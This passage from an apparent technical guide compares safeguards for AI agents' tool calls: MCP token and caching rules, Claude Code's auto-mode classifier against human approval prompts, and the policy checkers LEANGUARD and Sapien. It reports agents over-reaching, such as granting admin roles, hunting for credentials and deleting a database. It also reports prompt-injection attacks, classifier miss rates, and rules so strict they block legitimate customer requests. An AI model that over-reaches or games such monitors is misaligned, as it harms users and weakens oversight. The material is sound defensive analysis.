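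### A withdrawn right and a cached list

Hosts can reuse a tool list until it expires. The shop's lists vary by role, so the proxy should label them `private`, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) then requires a separate cache for each access token. Suppose the lists last five minutes and an administrator takes refunds away from the payments agent:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The host fetches the payments agent's list, which includes `orders_refund` |
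| 10:02 | The administrator removes `payments` from the role |
| 10:03 | The model calls `orders_refund`, and the proxy refuses under the new policy |
| 10:05 | The list expires, and the host fetches a new one without the tool at its next use |

If the proxy had filtered only the tool list, the 10:03 call would have issued a refund. The specification requires servers to control access to each tool without relying on the cache label.

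A change notification from the proxy would shorten the gap, but only for hosts that have subscribed to such notifications. A host may also fetch the list early after an unexpected error, such as the refusal at 10:03. But if it can't reach the server, it may keep using an expired list, so the tool could stay visible well after 10:05.

The official software kits leave much of this to developers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, servers built with the Python kit send a lifetime of zero and the label `private` unless the developer changes them. Hosts can then fetch a new list every time, which takes more requests. The TypeScript kit reuses a list without contacting the server while the list is still fresh.

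A cached list is harmless if the proxy checks each call, but an old token may still give the agent access it should have lost. Suppose the administrator moves the agent from the `payments` role to `support` without changing the policy. Uppala's proxy reads the role from the token, and the agent's existing token still contains `payments`. The agent could keep issuing refunds until the token expired, unless the shop revoked it and the proxy checked for revocation. The shop can limit the risk by issuing tokens that last only a few minutes, or by having the proxy look up the agent's current role on every call.

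### Stricter authorization

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization optional. A server that follows it must check the token on every request, accept only tokens issued for that server, and not pass other tokens along. The shop's gateway is the server from the host's side, so it can't forward the agent's token to the tool server behind it and needs its own credential for that server. The tool server then identifies the gateway as the caller, so the gateway has to supply the customer's identity separately if the refund handler is to check who owns the order.

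The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the revision mainly refines established authorization practice and adds no fundamentally new concepts. One refinement addresses what the Model Context Protocol specification calls a mix-up attack. A host may use many authorization servers, which log users in and issue tokens. An attacker who controls one of them might trick the host into sending that server a login code or token that an honest server issued.

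Hosts must now record which authorization server they expect a reply from and compare it with the identity in the reply before using the authorization code. Authorization servers "should" include their identity but don't have to. If a server omits it and hasn't announced that it would include it, the host skips the comparison and continues. The specification's developers expect to make the identity compulsory in a later revision. Another change in the Model Context Protocol change list prohibits hosts from reusing one authorization server's credentials with another.

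Companies can manage some of this access through the systems their staff already use to log in. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), an administrator can authorize a connector (an MCP server available in Claude) once, and users then inherit access through their existing groups. The announcement describes access to whole connectors, so the shop would still need rules for individual tools to let one group look up orders and another issue refunds through the same server.

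Under the specification, a server that receives a valid token that lacks the required scopes should return the status 403 and name the missing scopes. A host acting for a user should then request a broader token and try again. If the support agent's refund call failed this way, the host could ask for permission to issue refunds. Whether the agent gets that permission depends on the authorization server and, if that server asks for consent, on the person who answers. The shop should therefore configure its authorization server never to grant refund scopes to the support agent, even if the person consents.

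## Human approval compared with an automated classifier

A role doesn't determine whether a particular refund is right, so many hosts use approval prompts to let the user decide. Claude Code did this by default until 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, most approvals come from a classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's calls.

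Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March as a research preview. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with evidence that the classifier stops far more dangerous commands than people do.

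### Approval fatigue

People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they think the plan is dangerous.

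The steps users take to avoid prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, almost half of the active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, which runs nearly everything without asking. So for many people, the realistic alternative to a classifier was no check.

### Which calls reach the classifier

Deny and ask rules still apply in auto mode, and Claude Code checks them before it consults the classifier:

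| Call | Result in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Matches a deny rule | Claude Code blocks it |
| Matches an ask rule | Claude Code prompts the user |
| Only reads files, or matches a narrow allow rule | It runs |
| Edits a file inside the project | It usually runs |
| Anything else, such as a shell command, a web request or an MCP tool | The classifier decides |

Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that covers every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic offers a setting that suspends them too for shell commands. This setting adds a short wait before each command.

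The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its earlier calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent might use its explanations to talk the classifier into approving a bad action, and injected instructions usually enter through tool results. In Anthropic's tests, adding both kinds of text also made the classifier worse at catching actions that go beyond what the user authorized.

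The drawback is that the classifier lacks some of the facts it needs. If a shop worker asked Claude Code to deal with the broken lamp, the classifier could judge that a refund fits the request but couldn't check the amount, because the lamp's price was in a tool result, which the classifier doesn't see. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts separately, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

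Delegation between agents creates another gap because the second agent treats the first agent's instructions as if a user had written them. The classifier therefore checks the delegated task at handoff, when it can still compare the task with the user's original request.

Each review has up to two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the call, the second reasons at length and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the effect on an early version:

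| | Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 | Over-reaching calls missed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

### What counts as the user's consent

The classifier applies more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security or interfering with other people's work. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, but Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the call because the role granted far more access than the user had requested.

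Most of these rules don't apply if the user has asked for the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The others apply whatever the user asks, including the default rule against sending confidential data to outsiders.

Anthropic's examples of what the auto mode classifier should block include an agent that meets a login error and starts looking for other credentials. PocketOS's agent did much the same before it deleted the database, but it ran in Cursor, so auto mode was not involved.

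In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt. A user who reads an approval prompt doesn't have to infer what they agreed to, because they know what they meant.

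Companies can add their own rules in ordinary language, which the classifier has to interpret. An individual developer's exception can override some of these rules. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the company's managed settings.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to approval prompts. The limit of 20 catches sessions where the agent keeps attempting risky calls between permitted ones. If nobody is present to answer, as in a scheduled run, Claude Code ends the run.

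*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 programming agents, describes the same refusal count. It adds that each background agent keeps its own count, and that Claude Code refuses a background agent's calls if they would otherwise need an approval prompt.

After a wrong block, the agent usually needs one retry, since it can carry on by another route. The arrangement also reserves the user's attention for sessions in which something has gone wrong. However, when prompts do appear, the user may still approve them out of habit, as with any other prompt.

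### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do programming work in a test environment. The testers knew about the evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, to measure whether the tester would approve it. Only the text changed, so approving the command caused no damage.

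The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
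| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the testers would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding human review of every command would therefore have improved safety very little.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate didn't change. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session doesn't explain why they approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands even at the start. They may have developed a habit of approving prompts in earlier work, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

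That second possibility limits what the study can show about ordinary users. The testers had no data of their own at risk, and a developer might read a command more carefully if it would delete their own company's database. Anthropic was also studying its own product just before making it the default. Still, these weaknesses would have to be very large to reverse the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

The choice of commands matters more for the classifier's 89%. A command inserted into a session probably has little to do with what the user asked for, so the classifier was unlikely to make its usual error in real cases, which was to mistake a partly relevant request for consent. The study also tested only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked every call would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore has to be read together with the rate of wrongly blocked calls. Anthropic reports a rate of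 0.4%, based on its own employees' work and an earlier version of the classifier.

Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. When auto mode first appeared, he preferred a sandbox because its limits are fixed, while a model's judgment can vary.

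Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack auto mode. In tests by Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In a prompt injection evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even with permission checks off, so the Trajectory Labs result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

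### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

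This comparison uses real work, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to manual approval or auto mode. Developers may have kept manual approval for production systems, where a mistake is more likely to be serious, and used auto mode for safer tasks. The manual sessions would then contain more harm even if both checks worked equally well.

The percentages also describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because dangerous calls that the classifier blocked also attracted attention:

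```
manual:  1% flagged × 6.3% harmful = 0.063% of all manual sessions
auto:    3% flagged × 2.4% harmful = 0.072% of all auto sessions
```

Serious harm would then be slightly more common in auto mode. These flagging rates are invented, and the real ones might favour auto mode even more strongly, but the published percentages can't show which mode is safer without the real rates. A randomized trial on real projects would be much better evidence. For example, a company could randomly assign the starting mode for a month and count serious incidents across all sessions.

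### An outside stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with unclear limits, four months before it became the default. They wrote 128 prompts about four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Given these prompts in isolated test systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 state-changing actions.

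Of these, 142 went beyond the user's request, and auto mode let 115 of them through (81%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions (20%). The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks off, a difference of about four tasks.

An action counted as over-reaching if it affected anything outside a fixed list of permitted targets. The researchers built each list from the ticket number, owner and environment that applied to the request. For "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" in the development environment, the agent could cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`, a colleague's job with the same ticket number. A model checked each action against these lists, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

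The definition is strict. The researchers treated colleagues' jobs as off limits even when a prompt asked about "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, without the word "my". An agent should hesitate before cancelling a colleague's work, but a classifier could hardly infer that limit from the request, and it didn't receive the lookup results that might have shown who owned each job.

### Why the failure rates differ

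| Test | What counted as dangerous | What auto mode let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | A clearly dangerous command inserted into a prompt | 116 of 1,053 (11%) |
| Anthropic's real cases | An action that an employee refused or someone flagged later | 17% of 52 |
| Ji and colleagues | Any action on a target outside the permitted list | 115 of 142 (81%) |

Most of the difference is probably due to how hard the cases were. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, with names that differed by a letter or a digit. They say their test measures one hard kind of work and warn against comparing its 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%.

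Anthropic's 52 cases also came from actions that somebody had noticed, whereas Ji and colleagues counted every action. If an agent cancelled the wrong job and nobody realized, Anthropic's collection would not include it. Noticeable mistakes may well be easier for a classifier to catch.

Ji and colleagues found that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review by the classifier. Of those edits, 51 were over-reaching, which raised the overall share of over-reaching actions allowed, but not by much. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier allowed 64 of 91 over-reaching ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (32%).

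Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 failures. Without those tasks, the failure rate falls from 81% to 64% (37 of 58). The test still supports the conclusion that auto mode often failed when the limits of a request were unclear, but 81% is not a reliable estimate for other kinds of work.

The researchers and Anthropic also disagree about what a vague request permits. In some prompts the user only remarked that a stale job "could use attention", and the researchers counted cancelling it as permitted. Anthropic instructs its classifier not to treat such remarks as authorization. Some of the 22 actions that the researchers counted as wrongly blocked may therefore be ones that Anthropic intended the classifier to block.

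Ji and colleagues didn't test people on the same actions, so their results don't show that manual approval would have done better. Someone who saw a command to cancel `job-dev-4812-s` would have needed to notice the last letter and know that it referred to a colleague. The classifier has changed since April, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

### Commands whose text reveals too little

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, included auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier. It used 682 programming tasks in which an agent could cause harm while carrying out an ordinary request. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval. In a second set of 102 tasks, where the harm came from a program that a command started, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. Because the study substituted OpenAI's model, these results are more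 a test of auto mode's design than of Anthropic's own classifier.

Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the text the classifier judges. A command such as `make clean` runs instructions stored in the project, so it can remove temporary files in one project and source code in another. A person at an approval prompt has the same problem because they read the same text.

The researchers' own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, with the network off, and then has a model review the changes. If the model rejects them, the system restores the earlier state. The harm rates fell to 6.7% and 7.8%. A list of changes would probably help a human reviewer too, though the researchers tested only a model. This method doesn't suit every tool. For example, a refund call moves real money, so it can't be tried on a copy unless the payment service offers a test version.

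### When to ask a person

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and writes in the engineering post that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Its own study found that people missed 86% of dangerous commands, but those people were answering one prompt among many, not setting aside time to check a single important change.

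The best argument for asking a person is that the classifier's mistakes are usually about what the user agreed to. If it's unclear whether "clean up the PR" includes a force push, the user can answer in seconds. People also know things that no tool call contains, such as a colleague's plan to use the staging database that afternoon. An interruption is a minor inconvenience compared with the loss of a production database, so asking can be worthwhile even if the person catches only some of the mistakes.

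The argument for human approval is much weaker for routine calls. People who must approve hundreds of them learn to click without reading, and an important prompt then looks like all the others. Showing fewer prompts is not enough by itself, since testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. None of these studies measured how well people do when prompts are both rare and informative, so the benefit of such prompts is plausible but unproven.

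Suppose the shop's agent makes 400 calls a day, of which four are refunds above £50. A worker could give four requests proper attention, provided the prompt contains what they need to decide. A bare call with an order number and `amount: 95` tells them very little. This version is more useful:

```
Refund £95 on order 4417?
Complaint:         one broken lamp
Price of the lamp: £40
Already refunded:  £0
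```

The worker can see at once that £95 is too much. The prices should come from the order system, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. The shop's tool server would therefore have to supply this prompt.

For the shop and for a company like PocketOS, a sensible division might be:

| Action | Check before it runs |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | None beyond the agent's normal access rights |
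| Refund the listed price of a returned item | The handler's own checks |
| Refund more than £50 | A worker, who sees the order and the complaint |
| Change a file in a test project | The classifier, with an earlier copy to restore |
| Delete a production database | An engineer, who sees its name, environment and backups |

Claude Code can combine these methods, because an ask rule produces a prompt even in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the rule also produces a prompt in `bypassPermissions`, and a non-interactive run refuses the call because nobody can answer. An overnight job would therefore have to leave its large refunds for a worker to approve in the morning.

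A company can also test whether its approvers are paying attention by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. It could occasionally show a worker a prompt for an obviously wrong refund, with no real payment behind it, and record the answer. If workers approve most of these, the company should reduce the number of prompts or improve their wording before relying on them to protect anything important.

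## Policies that depend on the task and the state of the account

A worker deciding whether to approve a £95 refund for a lamp has to know the lamp's price and whether the customer has already received money for it. A program can look up the same facts and apply a fixed rule to them. Role-based filtering can't, because it uses only the agent's role and the tool's name.

*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a retail case in which an agent tried to refund a $989.70 tablet to the customer's credit card. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A check compared the proposed destination with the order's payment history and blocked the tool call. The customer protested but accepted a refund to the gift card.

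Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, distinguishes stateless policies from stateful ones. A stateless policy, such as "No refund above £50", can be checked using only the request. Checking a stateful policy, such as "No second refund for the same lamp", requires records that earlier actions have changed.

Two systems from late 2026 enforce stateful policies. LEANGUARD applies rules that a business writes once for all its conversations, while Sapien, from Google, has a model write a new policy for each task.

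### How LEANGUARD decides on a call

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool call as a proposed change of state, such as an order going from no refunds to £40 refunded. The system checks whether the policy permits that change.

The model emits an ordinary tool call, which the host intercepts. A component called the domain adapter then takes a snapshot of the relevant records and works out the facts the policy needs, such as who owns the order. Text in tool results doesn't count as evidence. If a delivery note contains a claim that the customer has already agreed to a charge, the claim may mislead the model but doesn't affect the check.

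LEANGUARD evaluates these facts against rules in Lean, a programming language that can also express and check mathematical proofs. Rules can refer to earlier events, for example to require that the agent has read an order before changing it. There are three kinds of rule, which combine as follows:

```
allow the call if
    at least one permit covers it
    and every requirement that applies is met
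    and no applicable prohibition matches
    and no rule failed for lack of data
```

The last condition matters for rules that contain "not". Suppose a rule requires that the shop has not already refunded the lamp, but the refund history fails to load. A program that treated the missing history as empty would allow the call. LEANGUARD treats it as an error and blocks the call.

Some actions also need the customer's confirmation. The host shows the customer the exact action, and the confirmation can be used only once, for those arguments and that state of the records. Agreement to a £40 refund therefore can't authorize a £95 refund or a second £40 refund.

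### One refund rule and three calls

The shop could write its refund policy as a set of preconditions. The version below is invented and uses plain words in place of Lean. It assumes that the shop keeps a complaint record that names the broken item:

```
permit   orders_refund
require  the order belongs to the logged-in customer
require  the order was delivered and the return period is open
require  the customer confirmed this order and this amount
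require  amount > 0
require  refunded + in_flight + amount <= price of the item
```

`refunded` is the money the shop has already paid back for that item. `in_flight` covers refunds that the host has sent to the payment service without learning the result. The table applies the last requirement to three calls about the £40 lamp:

| Call | Refunded | In flight | Total with this call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
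| £40, first attempt | £0 | £0 | £40 | Allow |
| £40 again, after the payment service's reply is lost | £0 | £40 | £80 | Refuse |
| £95, with no earlier attempt | £0 | £0 | £95 | Refuse |

The repeated call fails because LEANGUARD records a reservation before it runs a tool. If the outcome remains unknown, the reservation stays and the system doesn't retry automatically. The shop can release the £40 once the payment service confirms that the refund failed. The £95 call fails even if the customer has confirmed it, because the customer's consent doesn't change the lamp's price.

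Zhou and Zhang point out that idempotency keys help only if the agent repeats the same request. After a timeout, an agent may instead split the £40 refund into two payments of £20 or switch to another tool. The rule above blocks the £20 payments because it limits the amount and still counts the original £40 as in flight. It wouldn't stop the agent from issuing a £40 voucher through a different tool unless the shop counted vouchers too.

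The refund handler in the section on vulnerable servers made similar checks in its own code. Peng objects that changing such a policy means changing trusted code, and that a reviewer can't easily see which facts the policy uses. A separate policy is easier to review and can apply to several tools at once. The handler should still keep its own checks, in case a call reaches it by another route.

### What the proof covers

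Sankar and colleagues prove that LEANGUARD's decision procedure matches a separate mathematical definition of what its policies mean. For every policy and every history of events, any call the procedure allows satisfies the policy under that definition. Lean checks these proofs when a developer builds the policy, so no proof is needed when an agent makes a call.

This rules out a class of bugs in the checking program, but it doesn't show that the policy is right. Suppose the shop had written "price of the order" instead of "price of the item" in the last requirement. The repeated refund would bring the total to £80, which is below £95, so LEANGUARD would apply the rule as written and pay the customer twice.

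The guarantee also holds only if the evidence is accurate. If the order system wrongly lists the lamp at £400, the policy permits a £400 refund. Some evidence in the experiments was faulty. The adapter mishandled the precision of prices, which stopped 72 calls. Those errors were on the safe side, but a separate model that simulated the customer's confirmation screen sometimes produced wrong approvals, including one that dropped a limit the customer had set on the payment. Sankar and colleagues state that their proof does not cover turning free conversation into a record of consent.

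Finally, every call with consequences has to pass through LEANGUARD, and an action that takes another route gets no protection from it.

### When the facts change after the check

A decision can be correct when the system makes it but wrong by the time the action happens. Peng calls this stale authorization. In his example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 budget credits for the day, and two agents each want to transfer one credit. The system checks both requests while the total is still 9, so it allows both transfers and the total reaches 11. The transfers come from different accounts, so a system that looks only for two changes to the same account would find no conflict.

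Human approval makes the gap longer. If large overnight refunds wait for a worker to approve them in the morning, as the previous section suggested, a colleague might already have refunded the same order by phone. The system should check the order again after the worker approves, or reserve the money when it first requests approval.

Locking every record until each action finishes would also prevent stale decisions, but unrelated refunds would have to wait. Peng's prototype, MasuGate, protects only the facts a decision depends on, so other work can continue. In a scripted purchasing test without a language model, MasuGate avoided policy violations, while two existing policy systems allowed purchases based on outdated budgets and stock.

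An approval also has to allow only one action, even if several attempts to use it arrive at once. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to one exact action with a single-use permission. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded. The test was small and stored the permissions in one program's memory, so it doesn't show how the design would perform across several servers.

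### Correcting a refused call

When LEANGUARD refuses a call, it can return the rule that failed and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. In the experiments, this feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 with a bare refusal to 719, mostly because agents repeated themselves less. Agents then met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. Both percentages are low, partly because agents should never have attempted many of the refused actions.

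Lean can also search for a corrected call without the model. The search tries up to 32 small edits, such as a different payment method, and returns an edited call only with a proof that the policy allows it. Someone has to define in advance which edits preserve what the user wanted, because a call that satisfies every rule, such as a refund of one penny, might still be useless to the customer.

Sankar and colleagues tested this search on 1,613 refusals recorded during the experiments. In 252 of them, an argument's value was at fault, and the search found a permitted edit for 88, typically within 2 milliseconds. Sixty-four of these edits sent a refund to the original payment method, the same correction as in the tablet case. Agents never received the edits, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have helped agents finish more tasks.

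### LEANGUARD's results

Sankar and colleagues used two benchmarks and five Qwen models, ranging from very small to 27 billion parameters. In τ²-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a phone company under a written policy. The researchers turned the parts of those policies that tools can enforce into 45 rules, which a model drafted and people corrected.

Without LEANGUARD, agents made at least 33 changes that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%). With LEANGUARD they made none, which follows from the design, since the system runs only the calls that its rules allow. The more informative result is the cost:

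| Tasks completed in τ²-bench | No check | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Sankar and colleagues report that task success with feedback "does not change significantly". This is true of the total, but success in retail fell by almost eight points. One possible reason is a retail rule that lets an agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's policy. Of the 1,702 stopped calls, 158 broke this rule. A shop that adopted the system would need to look for rules like this, because they block legitimate requests from customers.

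The other benchmark, DTap, tests resistance to direct attacks, in which the user asks for something harmful, and indirect attacks, in which the instruction is hidden in data that the agent reads. LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

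The main reason is that the agents had no permission to change anything in this test. A refund agent with the same settings would resist nearly every attack but never issue a refund. In finance, the attack success rate and the completion rate for legitimate tasks both fell to zero. Only the telecom results show protection without that loss, because legitimate telecom tasks rarely require changes. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while agents completed about 75% of legitimate tasks with or without LEANGUARD.

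In the attacks that still succeeded, the agent said something harmful, such as telling a customer the wrong amount for a bill. LEANGUARD can't prevent this because it checks only tool calls.

### How Sapien writes a policy for each task

A general-purpose assistant has no fixed job that a company could use to write rules in advance. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `send_money`. The assistant should use it if the user asks it to "refund the person who sent me money last week", but a payment would be theft if the user had asked for a summary of their inbox. A permanent rule would have to allow both payments or neither.

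Sapien therefore starts each task by having a model write a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy lists the calls the agent may make, in what order and with what arguments. The model writes it before the agent reads any emails or web pages, so text in them can't influence the policy. A separate program then checks every call against the policy.

For the refund request, a policy in Sapien's notation might look like this:

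```
list_transactions@past
  . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_me_last_week),
               amount=PREDICATE(matches_a_payment))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@past` saves the list of transactions under the name `past`. The two predicates are short Python functions, also written by the model, that compare the proposed recipient and amount with the saved list. The agent can't send money until it has read the transactions, and then it can send money only once. For the inbox summary, the policy would leave out `send_money`, so an injected instruction to pay someone would fail even if the agent obeyed it.

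Some requests don't contain enough information for a complete policy. If the user says "do the tasks on my TODO list", the policy at first permits only fetching the list. Sapien then has the model write the rest of the policy from the list's contents. This is reasonable because the user has asked the agent to follow that list, but anyone who can edit the list can influence the policy.

Other conditions, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document, are too vague for ordinary code to check. A policy can have another model answer yes or no instead. Injected text might fool that model, but the fixed parts of the policy would still apply, so the email could go only to the permitted address.

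### When the generated policy is wrong

A policy can be too loose because the request is vague. If the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either of them. The model can also write a looser policy than the request justifies. In one test, the policy limited which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be, so an attacker could have redirected the money. The refund policy above has a similar weakness, because it checks the recipient and the amount separately. If Alice sent £10 last week and Bob sent £500, the agent could pay Alice £500.

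Policies that are too tight block legitimate work. The model writes them without seeing the data, so they may not match what the data contain. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". Another blocked an update to the user's rent because the request called it a standing order and the records listed it as a one-time payment.

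When Sapien blocks a call, it returns the condition that failed, which often helps the agent if there is another way to do the task. On the longer of its two benchmarks, agents recovered from 84% of blocked calls within one retry. On the shorter one, a permitted call followed only 17 of 54 refusals. Most of the 54 refusals blocked the one change that the task required, so the agent had no alternative.

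### Sapien's results

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks that involve more than 600 tools.

Instead of counting how often an attack fooled a model, the researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely. They then looked for any sequence of calls that the policy permitted and that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a demanding test, because it gives no credit for the model's own resistance to prompt injection. They also tested a simpler check, in which a model writes a list of permitted tools for each task:

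| | AgentDojo, 949 attacks | Toolathlon, 212 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked by a list of tools | 83–87% | 32% |
| Attacks blocked by Sapien | 93–95% | 65% |
| Tasks lost with Sapien | 1–5 of 97 | Success rate within 4% of an unrestricted agent's |
| Average time per task, no policy | 12–62 seconds | 548 seconds |
| Average time per task, Sapien | 66–144 seconds | 679 seconds |

The Toolathlon figures come from Gemini 3.8 Flash alone. The attacks mostly misused tools that the task needed, which is why a list of permitted tools did so little to stop them. Tiffany and colleagues wrote these attacks themselves, because the benchmark has none, so the 65% depends partly on their choices.

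On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to block depended on the meaning of text. For example, an attacker could get the agent to write "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback that recommended rejection. The agent has permission to write the file, and no simple rule can determine which verdict is right.

The extra time goes mainly into writing policies. On Toolathlon, where tasks take several minutes anyway, Sapien spent an average of 148 seconds per task writing them. On AgentDojo, writing them took about two thirds of the total time. A customer waiting for a reply about a lamp would notice that delay.

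### Blocked harm and completed tasks

A check that refuses every call will block every harmful one, so the share of harmful calls blocked means little without the share of legitimate tasks that agents still complete. LEANGUARD's DTap results come close to this extreme. The two systems' figures also aren't directly comparable, because Sankar and colleagues counted attacks that succeeded against particular models, while Tiffany and colleagues counted attacks that a policy would permit.

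A more precise policy can block more attacks and also let agents complete more tasks. On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked twice as many attacks as the list of tools did, and its agents completed more tasks. A list can only permit or withhold a tool for the whole task. In one AgentDojo task, the model withheld `send_email` because the agent might leak data, and the task then failed because it required a reply. Sapien could permit emails only to the original sender.

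That precision takes extra work in both systems. LEANGUARD needs people to review rules for each business, and its DTap tests also required reviewed descriptions of 199 tools. Sapien doesn't require human review of its policies, but each task has to wait for a new policy, and nobody checks that policy before it takes effect.

### Whose request sets the limits

Sapien doesn't check whether users are entitled to what they request. This suits a personal assistant that manages its owner's accounts, but not the shop's support agent, because its requests come from customers. If a customer wrote "refund me the full £95 for order 4417", a policy that followed the request would permit a £95 refund. The shop's own rules have to determine what the customer is owed, which is the kind of decision LEANGUARD makes.

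Fixed rules with a lasting record are also better at preventing duplicate refunds, because a Sapien policy covers only one task. If the customer returned the next day with the same complaint, the new policy would have no record of the earlier refund unless the model required a check of the order's history. Within one task, Sapien prevents a second payment after a timeout only if the host reports the first call as completed. Otherwise, Sapien remains at the payment step and a second payment still matches the policy.

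Sapien would be more useful for the shop's own staff. A worker might tell an assistant to "refund the broken lamp on order 4417". The generated policy could limit the assistant to that order and the lamp's listed price, so an instruction injected into a delivery note couldn't redirect the money. The shop's fixed rules would still apply to the resulting call and catch a duplicate refund if a colleague had already made one.

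### Related designs

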